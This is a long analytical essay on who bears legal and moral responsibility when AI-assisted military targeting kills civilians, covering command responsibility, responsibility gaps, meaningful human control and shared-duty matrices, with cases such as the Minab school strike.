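Article 28 also requires the crimes to have resulted from the superior's failure to exercise proper control. The United States is a party to neither treaty, but the ICRC regards command responsibility as part of customary law, which binds all states.

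"Should have known" is a negligence standard, and war crimes law usually requires more than negligence. The lower standard makes the doctrine of command responsibility attractive to anyone who worries that AI will let commanders plead ignorance.

### Why software makes a poor subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that the doctrine of command responsibility can cover autonomous systems. A commander can withdraw or replace such a system and limit it to a certain area, target or period, which resembles the control officers have over soldiers. Spadaro (2023) replies in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that commanders make the same decisions about all their weapons, including howitzers, which are not considered subordinates. The ICC's judges listed signs of effective control that include the power to promote and discipline people and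 to make sure that they follow orders. Military training relies on soldiers' common sense and basic morality, and the threat of punishment works only on someone who can fear it.

Spadaro's second objection is harder to answer. Command responsibility requires a subordinate whom a court could punish to have committed a crime, complete in all its elements. One of those elements is a guilty state of mind, which software does not have. Treating the human operator as the subordinate often fails too. An operator who honestly believed what the screen showed committed no crime, so the commander cannot be liable as a superior.

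Scharf and Bazzy propose that judges adapt the doctrine by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train would become a duty to ensure that the system is properly designed and tested, and the duty to intervene would require monitoring the system and having a means to stop it. The people behind the system would face any discipline. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders of a kind, because they shape what the system recommends.

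The proposal would give commanders a strong reason to test what they use. But it keeps the low standard of negligence while loosening the conditions that made that standard fair. A general can order a battalion to stop, but a programmer who left the project two years ago cannot stop the software, let alone the officers using it. Scharf and Bazzy also acknowledge that "should have known" is hard to apply to a system whose workings are opaque.

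The doctrine still applies where people commit the crimes. Article 28 applies as written if operators knowingly use a targeting program in a way that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, and their commander learns of it and does nothing.

### Liability for ordering an attack

A commander can also be directly liable for her own decision to attack. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who order a crime and people who commit one through someone else, even if that person is innocent. Suppose a commander knows that a building is a clinic and tells an unsuspecting drone crew to destroy it. The crew's innocence does not protect her, and the court does not need to treat the drone or the software as her subordinate.

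To hold a commander directly liable, a prosecutor need not show that a subordinate committed a crime, but must prove the commander's own state of mind, usually to a higher standard than under command responsibility. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof concludes that nobody is directly liable if nobody intended the violation or acted recklessly. A commander who carelessly relied on faulty software can therefore escape both forms of liability. Carelessness is usually not enough for direct liability. It would be enough for command responsibility, but that also requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and in this case there is none.

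A further problem is that failing to stop an attack could be a crime in one court and not in another. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a weapon programmed to destroy tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians. A person who could stop it and chooses not to seems plainly guilty. But Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that a crime can generally be committed by omission only if it is defined by a result. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks this way, as attacks that cause death or serious injury. The Rome Statute punishes the conduct of directing an attack at civilians, whether or not anyone dies.

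### When a mistaken attack is a crime

If a program marks a clinic as an enemy command post and a commander orders a strike on it, her liability for attacking civilians depends on her state of mind.

| State of mind | Example | Liability for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | She knows that it is a clinic | Yes |
| Recklessness | Staff have warned her that the program confuses clinics with command posts; she has time to check and does not | Disputed |
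| Negligence | The warning is in a file that she should have read | Generally not for this war crime, though a court-martial might convict her of neglecting her duty |
| Reasonable mistake of fact | Recent evidence from several sources pointed to a command post | No |

The dispute over recklessness matters most for AI. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and Justice in Conflict notes that the ICC's judges in the Katanga case read it as excluding recklessness. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough when it applied the Protocol's word "wilfully" to the siege of Sarajevo. The Rome Statute also gives a commander who makes an honest mistake more protection than the table might suggest. If the crime requires intent, even an unreasonable mistake can defeat the charge, provided the judges believe she really made it.

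Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has studied how such rules apply when people work with machines. The institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article in which she considers a lower standard, dolus eventualis, which is met when a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. Bo found that even this standard would often not be met, because automation changes what people perceive and understand. For example, someone who never sees the signs that a building is civilian can hardly accept the risk of hitting a civilian building.

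Her comments on Minab are more favourable to prosecution. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo explains that failing to take precautions breaches the law but is not in itself a war crime, though a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thought the failures at Minab were so obvious that those who planned the strike would find it hard to deny at least consciously accepting the risk. This inference is strong against anyone who saw a recent image of the school or set aside a warning about old data, but much weaker against an officer who saw only a military label. In a connected system, many officers may see only that label.

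A known error rate presents a different difficulty. Lavender is a system that reportedly marks suspected members of armed groups. Scharf and Bazzy write that Israeli forces began using it widely once its accuracy reached 90%. The Israeli military disputes such descriptions of its software. If the figure is right, a commander who approves 1,000 of its targets can expect about 100 to be wrong but does not know which. A prosecutor could argue that she knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events, which is close to the wording of Article 30. Her lawyer could answer that she believed each individual target was nine times more likely to be lawful than not. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not specify what probability of error counts as doubt.

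Some writers think the resulting accountability gaps are no different from those that already exist for human error. A soldier who fires at a vehicle after honestly mistaking it for an enemy tank also commits no war crime, and the law professor Kevin Jon Heller expects machines to make fewer such errors than people do. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that human and machine errors are increasingly part of the same sequence, so it makes little sense to count them separately. She also suspects that armed forces use the word "mistake" to hide failures built into their procedures.

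Jenks imagines a piloted aircraft and an AI-enabled one, both under the same commander, that each mistake a school for a command post. If the errors were unforeseeable, perhaps nobody is criminally liable for the first strikes. If the commander sends both out again without correcting the fault, and they hit more wrong buildings, she could have foreseen those errors in either case. Jenks asks why anyone would excuse the pilot's first error but not the machine's.

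### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a danger in always looking for the responsible human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and its makers. Bo points to studies of aviation in which control gradually passed to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

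The military equivalent would be an intelligence officer with a long queue of targets. Bo quotes a source who described spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mostly to confirm that the target was male. Formally, that officer approved every strike, but the decision that mattered was to allow 20 seconds, and someone more senior probably made it.

Filler recognises the danger that operators will take the blame for systems in which they could not realistically intervene, while senior leaders plead that they knew too little. The remedy is to consistently apply the principle that responsibility follows authority. Most of the responsibility then belongs to whoever set the pace, and very little to the officer at the screen. This is a good answer, and it means that a force that punishes only its operators is not applying this view.

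But a commander can be in a crumple zone too. Jenks observes that other people set a system's risk tolerance before it reaches her, and she may never learn what they chose. She may not have chosen the system either, since the Pentagon has ordered its forces to adopt Maven. To blame her fairly, an inquiry would have to show that she had the time and information to doubt the target and the power to refuse it. If she had neither, Filler's own principle suggests that responsibility lies with the headquarters that imposed the system or the officials who bought it. Jenks mentions a proposal by Geoffrey Corn, another specialist in military law, to make testers criminally liable if they knew or should have known that a weapon might make an error, such as mistaking a school for a command post, and could have prevented it.

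### How far the comparison with staff work goes

Defenders of the view reply that commanders have always answered for work they did not do, and that no general checks every map reference. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* describes how the people who send a drone to an area rely on someone else's judgement that the area is worth watching, which is based on earlier intelligence and analysis. Filler gives the example of a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another ship through negligence. The navy still relieves her of command, because it was her job to build a crew that could sail safely without her.

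The comparison holds for accountability, since a superior can demand an explanation whether the bad advice came from a lieutenant or a language model. It does not extend to criminal liability. The captain loses command of her ship, but a court would have to examine what she herself did and knew before imprisoning her.

The case for this view also weakens where commanders depend on being able to question their staff. A lieutenant can admit that a photograph is old, or come back an hour later with second thoughts. Software can display a date or a confidence score if it is designed to, but the commander cannot count on it to raise a doubt that its designers did not anticipate. The lieutenant is also accountable for the advice. When the advice comes from a program, the commander has to account for work that she may be unable to reconstruct.

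Finally, a careless lieutenant misleads one headquarters, but a faulty model may be in use at dozens. When a navy replaces a captain, the new captain can retrain the crew. Replacing a commander who trusted a faulty model leaves the model in use everywhere else, and her successor will probably have no authority to change it.

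## The view that some machine decisions leave nobody to blame

People who hold that responsibility follows authority look for someone higher up when it would be unfair to blame the commander. Some philosophers think that certain machines behave in ways that nobody who built, bought or used them could control, so a wrongful death can leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody at any level can fairly be blamed.

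Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*, which discusses lifts, robot pets and a Mars rover, not weapons. Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* and concluded that it would be wrong to use them.

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently.
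2. Some machines learn, or choose their targets, in ways that people can neither predict nor control.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame the makers of such a machine, provided that they were not negligent and gave warning of its limits.
4. It is also unfair to blame the commander who sent it, because her order did not determine whom it attacked.
5. Nobody can blame the machine, because punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer.
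6. So when such a machine kills wrongfully, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.
7. Justice in war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths, above all those of civilians.
8. It is therefore wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody to answer.

Only Sparrow takes the last two steps. Matthias expected people to keep using learning machines and wanted a legal and moral way to deal with the gap.

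### Makers, commanders and machines

Matthias explains that the operating manual of an ordinary machine determines who is responsible for what it does. The operator is responsible if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Learning disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but cannot predict what one lift will do on a particular afternoon. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make errors, so engineers cannot remove them all without stopping it from learning.

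Many AI models do not keep learning once they are in use. The developer trains a model, freezes it and later installs a new version, which makes it easier to test than Matthias's lifts. But as Matthias also pointed out, nobody can read what a neural network has learned as a list of rules. Engineers find out how it behaves by giving it inputs and watching the outputs, and they may never try the input that later causes a failure.

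Sparrow imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly and has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow would blame the makers if they had been negligent, but otherwise thinks they are no more responsible than parents are for what their grown-up children do. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire answers for shells that land off target, which makes the commander seem a better candidate for blame, but Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. The more it does so, the greater the risk of punishing an officer for decisions she did not control.

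Sparrow doubts that destroying a machine would count as punishing it. The machine would have to suffer in a way that people took seriously enough to feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. If engineers ever built such a machine, sending it to war would no longer spare anyone, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are not mature enough to bear the blame.

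Sparrow limits the argument in two ways. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like artillery. He also accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody responsible. He objects only to weapons that typically do so, and one strike that nobody can explain would not be enough to condemn a weapon.

### When a person approves but cannot know the grounds

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would help for a time, but that a version of the problem would remain wherever people rely on AI for the facts. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot still makes the final decision, but she bases it on an earlier decision by the computer, which she could not check.

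Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues more broadly that commanders who rely on AI can no longer state the facts that made a target a military one, although the law of armed conflict assumes they can. They receive a score or a threat label calculated from hundreds of millions of numerical settings. The article describes an officer who approves the target as "ratifying a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect".

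This view does not fit all AI targeting. A commander may have drone video, an intercepted call and a patrol's report as well as an image model's label, and she can cite all of them. The attack at Minab was based on an old database entry that was false but easy to understand. Responsible Statecraft also holds that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes in a day. That is one strike every 86 seconds, but the pace does not show how much anyone checked, because many analysts work in parallel and staff prepare some targets in advance.

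The claim is much stronger where a score is the only evidence. Suppose a program marks a man as a fighter because of patterns in his movements and phone calls. The officer can say that the man scored 0.92, but not what he did to get that score. Somebody may still be to blame, because an attacker must do everything feasible to check a target. An officer who can cite only a number has arguably not done so, or her superiors have not let her.

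In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) sees the central problem as one of knowledge, namely whether people can still judge responsibly when they delegate critical functions to opaque software. Chateigner proposes several safeguards, including named accountable people and audits with undisclosed tests, and applies them in hindsight to eight cases from 1988 to 2025. Each safeguard would have addressed a known type of failure, but none is enough by itself. The earliest case came long before modern deep learning, so opaque neural networks cannot explain all eight.

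In her September 2026 essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz writes that a decade of scholarship has not closed the gap in any way that takes wider moral responsibility seriously. That scholarship has focused on making systems comply with the law, but what is lawful may still be wrong. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. For her, being responsible means answering to other people, which requires treating those affected by an attack as human beings and not as data points.

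Schwarz's account helps explain why naming an accountable officer in advance may not be enough. Sparrow holds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and the reasons for it. An officer can accept the blame for approving a target and still have no reason to give them except the system's score. Schwarz's account is less useful for deciding which of several people owes the relatives an answer.

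### Meaningful human control as the remedy

Most people who worry about a responsibility gap would rather prevent it than search for someone to blame afterwards, usually by requiring meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, brought this idea into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Scholars and governments took it up before anyone had worked out in detail what it required.

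The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" excludes a person who merely presses a button when a light comes on. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because it sets no minimum for what the human must do. It is also unclear what the loop is. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but only on the loop if it means keeping its distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase and require meaningful human control when its staff develop and select targets as well as when they attack. That requirement would also cover decision-support systems.

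In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave an influential definition of such control. They adapted it from a theory in the philosophy of free will about when people control their own actions. The definition sets two necessary conditions.

- Tracking: the system, including its human operators, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them.
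- Tracing: at least one person who helps to design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

A system can give the right answer without tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to do well, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. One can therefore test a targeting system for tracking by asking whether it would report children if they were present and report none if they were not.

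The idea of tracing comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. An investigator can look for a similar earlier choice in the history of a weapon, though the person who made that choice may not be the person who fired the weapon.

The Minab strike illustrates both conditions. The targeting process did not track the facts about the school, because the database entry did not change when the building, once part of the naval base, became a school. The database may have been right about the rest of the base, but perhaps only because nothing there had changed. If the planners meant to hit a naval facility, the process also failed to reflect their reasons.

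Whether the strike met the tracing condition depends on which account is right. If users and Palantir each relied on the other to catch old records, perhaps nobody both understood what the process would miss and expected to answer for it. Even then, an officer who could easily have found out what the software checked was "in a position to understand". If senior commanders bypassed warnings, as CNN's sources say, they could have understood both what the process would miss and that they would have to answer for it, so there would be no responsibility gap in their case.

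Neither condition requires an operator to watch the machine throughout, so this version of control avoids the main complaint of those who prefer meaningful human command. But it does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who uses a weapon because they know it cannot tell soldiers from civilians meets both conditions. The attack is a crime for which the commander can be held accountable.

It is harder to say whether real commanders can meet the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with it and whether staff could switch it off in time. They doubt that an official duty to consider all this makes a general able to do it, and they call for better training and for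 designs that let users inspect what they rely on.

### Who supports human control

The ICRC wants people to decide whether any attack is lawful. In the 2010s it reported that states broadly agreed that humans need to control the critical functions of weapons. Human Rights Watch drew on Sparrow's argument in its 2012 case against autonomous weapons, and it considers banning fully autonomous weapons equivalent to requiring meaningful human control.

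Pope Leo XIV took a similar position in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he presented on 25 May 2026. The encyclical calls it "not permissible" to entrust lethal, irreversible decisions to AI, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) says this builds on the church's long-held view. But the pope's reasons differ from Sparrow's. Sparrow argues from just war theory, which the encyclical calls "outdated", according to Gulf News' *Pope urges ‘disarming’ of artificial intelligence in major manifesto* (2026).

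### The reply that some risks are tolerable

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that a machine may kill a civilian without anyone being to blame, but deny that this makes it wrong to use the machine. They start with the example of a bridge, which engineers must build to withstand certain loads and weather. The engineers are to blame if it falls because they skimped on the concrete. But if they built it properly and it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have taken money from better uses.

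They apply the same reasoning to weapons. Public authorities would set the reliability a weapon must achieve, engineers would have to build it to that standard, and commanders would have to use it within its limits. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone met them, the weapon might still attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for that death.

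One objection is that the attacking army has made its own soldiers safer by shifting the risk to foreign civilians who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller respond by imagining a population of 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| Cut everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
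| Move risk to a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Cut everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Moving risk to a minority saves more lives than cutting it equally, but it exposes one million people to five times their original danger. The last policy leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could also leave nobody worse off, because soldiers who stay at home would face no risk and civilians on the other side would face less than before. The risk to those civilians must be lower than it would be from an all-human force, they argue, and as low as the technology allows. They would therefore regulate such weapons instead of banning them.

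This is a strong reply to the claim that every wrongful death needs a culprit. But an army could meet the first condition for each attack and fail it for the war as a whole. Suppose a new system cuts the share of attacks that wrongly hit civilians from 4% to 2% but lets the army attack 300 targets instead of 100. The number of wrongful attacks then rises from four to six. Without published error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven meets either condition.

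The second condition, that the risk was as low as it could have been, is also hard to meet. It is not met if an officer had 20 seconds to check a target and a few more minutes would have exposed a mistake. Nor was it met at Minab, where an easy check could have revealed the error, so neither case is like the flood that comes once in 300 years.

### The reply that using an unpredictable machine is already a fault

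Another reply is that a commander who chooses to use a weapon she knows she cannot predict is responsible for taking that chance, even if she does not control what happens next. In the same way, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result.

Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted and armed children. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. They argue that giving a deadly tool to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, however close to competent that person may be. Their example is handing a learner driver the car keys and letting her drive alone.

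Sparrow foresaw a version of this reply. He answers that it treats weapons sold as "smart" as if they were merely inaccurate, and that it holds officers responsible for choices they did not make. His answer is unconvincing because a commander can be at fault for a gamble without choosing its outcome. However, the reply assumes that the commander knew, or should have known, that the machine was unpredictable, and that she was free not to use it. An officer who received a well-tested system, with reassuring documents and an order to use it, may have had no way to recognise that she was taking a gamble.

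Together, the two replies give a workable test. If those who built, approved and used a weapon took all reasonable precautions, a remaining error may be nobody's fault. If they did not, the machine's independence does not excuse them.

### What survives

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument entirely and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Sparrow has since focused more on whether such weapons fail to respect their victims. In *Robots and respect*, he concedes that the strongest form of that argument works only if the robot itself does the killing, and not if people kill by means of it. The responsibility gap argument seems to face the same difficulty. If a weapon is a tool, its users are responsible for choosing it, however unpredictable it is. To relieve them of responsibility, it would have to be an agent in a much fuller sense than a program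 that ranks targets for purposes people have set.

A narrower argument still holds, based on a situation that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. Programmers know a machine's limits but assume that commanders will make the important decisions, while commanders accept that duty but overestimate the machine. Nobody both knows the limits and feels answerable. In a connected system this can happen at every link, since the people who know that a score's meaning has changed may never meet the officer who relies on it. Unlike the gap that Matthias described, this one does not follow from the nature of the machine, so armed forces can narrow it by training commanders and making suppliers disclose what their systems miss. Officials who know of the problem and do nothing are responsible for that, though it may be hard to show that any of them should have foreseen a particular death.

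If everyone did take reasonable precautions, nobody may be to blame, but the state can still explain its procedures and compensate the family. It may be unable to explain why this particular person was chosen. Giordano and Annett (2026) hold in *Controlling Command* that only systems that give clear reasoning for their actions should be authorised for combat. This would help only if the explanation described what had really produced the output. A safer rule would require, before each attack, evidence other than the score that the officer could state in her own words. A force that followed this rule would probably have to attack fewer targets.

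## The view that everyone who builds, connects and uses a system shares responsibility

A wrongful strike can follow from many small failings, none of which seems to deserve much blame. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the same difficulty in government, calling it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Coding errors, weak testing and obscure error messages all contributed, and no one person caused all of them.

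AI models make it even harder to distinguish each person's contribution. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains that training merges many people's judgements into one set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. A flaw in any one contribution can then spread everywhere the model is used.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses a common test under which a person is responsible for an outcome if she could have prevented it at some point. Suppose a nuclear launch requires the president to give an order and two officers to each turn a key. Any of the three could have stopped it, so all three are responsible. Now suppose three analysts decide on a target by majority vote, and all three wrongly approve it. None of them could have prevented the strike alone, because the other two votes were enough, so nobody is responsible under this test.

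Supporters of shared responsibility avoid that result by assigning duties in advance. Each analyst neglected a duty to check the evidence, and the same neglect by two colleagues is no excuse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) states the general principle that responsibility after a failure depends on the duties people had before it and extends only as far as those duties did.

### Eight roles and their duties

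The table shows one possible way to divide duties. One person can hold several roles, and a whole team may share a single role. "Trainer" here means the person who teaches others to use the system, not the one who trains the model.

| Role | What the person controls | What the person can know | What the person could answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | What enters a database and how often staff check it | How old each record is and which corrections are waiting | Leaving a reported error in place |
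| Developer | The training data and the design of the model | How the model performed in development and what its data left out | Ignoring or hiding a foreseeable fault |
| Tester | Which conditions the tests cover | Error rates under those conditions | Approving a system on tests unlike its real use |
| Integrator | Connections, thresholds and which warnings carry over | How one system's output affects the next | Losing a warning between systems, or not retesting after a change |
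| Trainer | What users learn about the system's limits | Which mistakes users make in exercises | Passing users who cannot recognise a known type of error |
| Operator | Whether to accept, question or pass on an output | What the screen shows, and anything she has time to look up | Skipping a check that she had the time and means to make |
| Lawyer | Legal advice on the system and on attacks | The rules, and the facts that staff supply | Approving an attack without asking for a missing fact |
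| Commander | Whether to attack, how fast to work and with how many staff | Staff reports, warnings and the results of earlier attacks | Setting a pace that rules out checking, or overriding a warning without good reason |

Data owners and developers may finish their work years before an attack. According to Responsible Statecraft, US forces in Pakistan and Yemen sometimes struck men because they were of military age and lived in a particular town. A model trained on records of those strikes could repeat the mistake. Laurie Blank of Emory University calls this "temporal accountability collapse", because the original misjudgement may have been made long before somebody dies. The delay makes evidence harder to find, but it does not remove anyone's duty. The data owner could have recorded how the labels were chosen, and the developer could have asked for that information.

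*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* objects that it is unfair to blame people who built or tested a system in good faith for an error that nobody knew about. But a tester can be at fault for not looking. If an army wants a system for use at night and a tester tries it only on daytime images, she is at fault for not knowing how it performs in the dark. Testers also need the power to act on what they find. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, lists safety reviews without a veto among the problems. If a tester advises against release and a manager overrules her, the manager should answer for the release.

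The operator's duty is less settled. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's targeting doctrine does not establish what standard a soldier must meet when acting on an AI-derived recommendation. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for automated cyber defence, offers a sensible minimum: a dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can both understand an action and override it in the time available. An operator with 20 seconds and little training cannot provide that oversight, so responsibility moves to whoever trained the operator and whoever set the pace. Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that if nobody has spelled out the roles, blame tends to fall on the operator, who is in the moral crumple zone.

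Lawyers already review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, but a review may no longer hold once the software changes. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan calls for repeated reviews, each signed by legal, technical and operational authorities. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* recommends that armed forces consider legality throughout a system's life, which would involve lawyers while engineers are still choosing data and thresholds.

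On this view, the commander is still responsible for the attack, the pace and the staffing, but not for a mislabelled image in a training set that she never saw and had no reason to doubt.

### Why integrators escape notice

Integrators are responsible for work such as connecting the Minab analyst's remarks with the main targeting database. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) consider them indispensable and widely neglected. Project managers, lawyers, systems engineers and human factors experts can all be integrators. They mediate between developers, who may know little about military affairs, and users, who may have little technical training.

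Integrators' work goes unnoticed when it is done well. The summary of NATO's AI strategy discusses AI development and use throughout, but mentions integration only in relation to interoperability. According to the 2025 preprint of *Integrators at War*, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error" when something goes wrong. Neither phrase covers a fault in the connection between two systems that each work on their own.

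The clearest example Müller and colleagues give involves no AI. In March 2025, senior US officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss an imminent attack in Yemen and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked and nobody hacked the app. An official's phone had saved a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion, and the phone could not verify whose number it was. Müller and colleagues are certain that well-trained integrators would have spotted the problem. That seems too confident, because the officials should not have been using Signal for this at all, and the staff who look after approved systems are not involved when people bypass those systems.

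Integrators may also be reluctant to object or report problems, because their users can be ministers or generals with the power to overrule them or dismiss those on temporary contracts. Testing is also difficult when a system has only a few powerful users who soon leave office. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory induction training, minimum standards for the role, required discussions with users and contracts that reflect the importance of the work. They also list ten matters for integrators to consider, from whether to use a system at all to how to shut it down. One task they describe is monitoring updates to the underlying model, because these "may wreak havoc on its integration".

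Müller and colleagues write about decisions to go to war, so not all of this applies to targeting. A targeting cell has more users and makes decisions more often, which gives integrators more to test. Müller and colleagues also acknowledge that not every integrator is weak, since integrators gain bargaining power when nobody can install a system without them. With Palantir and Maven, the difficulty may be finding someone at the company, or a government official working with it, who has accepted the duty to look for faults between systems.

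### Responsibility matrices and named officers

A responsibility matrix is a table that shows who must do which tasks. The best-known form is RACI, which stands for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) explains that several people can share responsibility for a task but only one can be accountable for it. An invented matrix for a targeting system might look like this:

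| Task | Data owner | Developer | Integrator | Operator | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add analysts' corrections to the target database | A, R | – | R | I | I |
| Retest the whole chain after a model update | C | C | A, R | I | I |
| Compare each target with a recent image | C | – | – | R | A |
| Decide whether to override a warning about old data | C | – | – | C | A, R |

*R: does the work. A: accountable for it. C: gives advice beforehand. I: hears about it.*

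If a row has no A, people can see the gap before anyone is hurt. If Central Command and the DIA had drawn up the first row, they would have had to decide who would move the analyst's remark from one system to the other. *Designing Accountable Systems* adds that the exercise helps to align what a person thinks her job is, what others think it is and what she actually does. These diverge over time, so people have to repeat the exercise. Discussing one row might have revealed the misunderstanding between Palantir and some Maven users over who was looking for contradictions.

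No single matrix will fit every system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) matches people to the stages of a system's life rather than to tasks, and leaves the cells blank because who is involved differs between systems. Khachatryan would embed the matrix in each system's records so that investigators could trace a decision to its source years later.

Australia has gone some way towards this. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), its defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for every AI-enabled function and prohibits transferring accountability to a technology. Officers must document each delegation and each transfer of accountability between them. These records matter because military personnel change posts often, and several officers may be in charge of a system over its lifetime.

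Making one person accountable may not be enough for a large system. In a focus group described in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a participant doubted that people would accept "a single person on a huge system". The alternatives were to make the supplier pay for damage or to employ enough staff to oversee the system properly. The group was discussing civilian software, but the doubt applies even more to a system as large as Maven. An Accountable Officer without staff, time or the power to suspend a system can do little more than take the blame.

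Another danger is that people satisfy the matrix only on paper. Longo, writing mainly about disaster response, describes how a principle such as meaningful human control becomes a checklist and then a prompt on an operator's screen. The operator who confirms the prompt remains formally responsible but may have lost any practical chance to object. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which concerns AI companies, suggests protecting people who object by revealing their names to the supervisor but not to the public, so that junior staff could say no without a penalty. The record would name anyone who overrode a warning. This would suit the Minab case well if CNN's account of bypassed warnings is right.

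### Eight cases in hindsight

In a counterfactual analysis of eight past cases, Chateigner considered how events might have gone if one thing had been different, and found no single safeguard sufficient. Naming accountable people was one of the safeguards, so the result supports combining named roles with other checks. It gives no reason to expect that naming people would prevent many deaths on its own.

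Such an analysis is better at producing ideas than at measuring how well they work. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) notes that people have often dismissed counterfactual thinking as rumination or bias, though it can yield plans for the future where many causes combine. An analyst who knows how a case ended also knows which warning mattered, but staff at the time may have seen it among hundreds of others. Eight cases cannot show how often forces with such safeguards failed anyway, or how often forces without them came to no harm. The method also has to assume that a named person would have done her duty. At Minab, a named officer might have forwarded the analyst's remark, or might have been too busy to do so, like everyone else.

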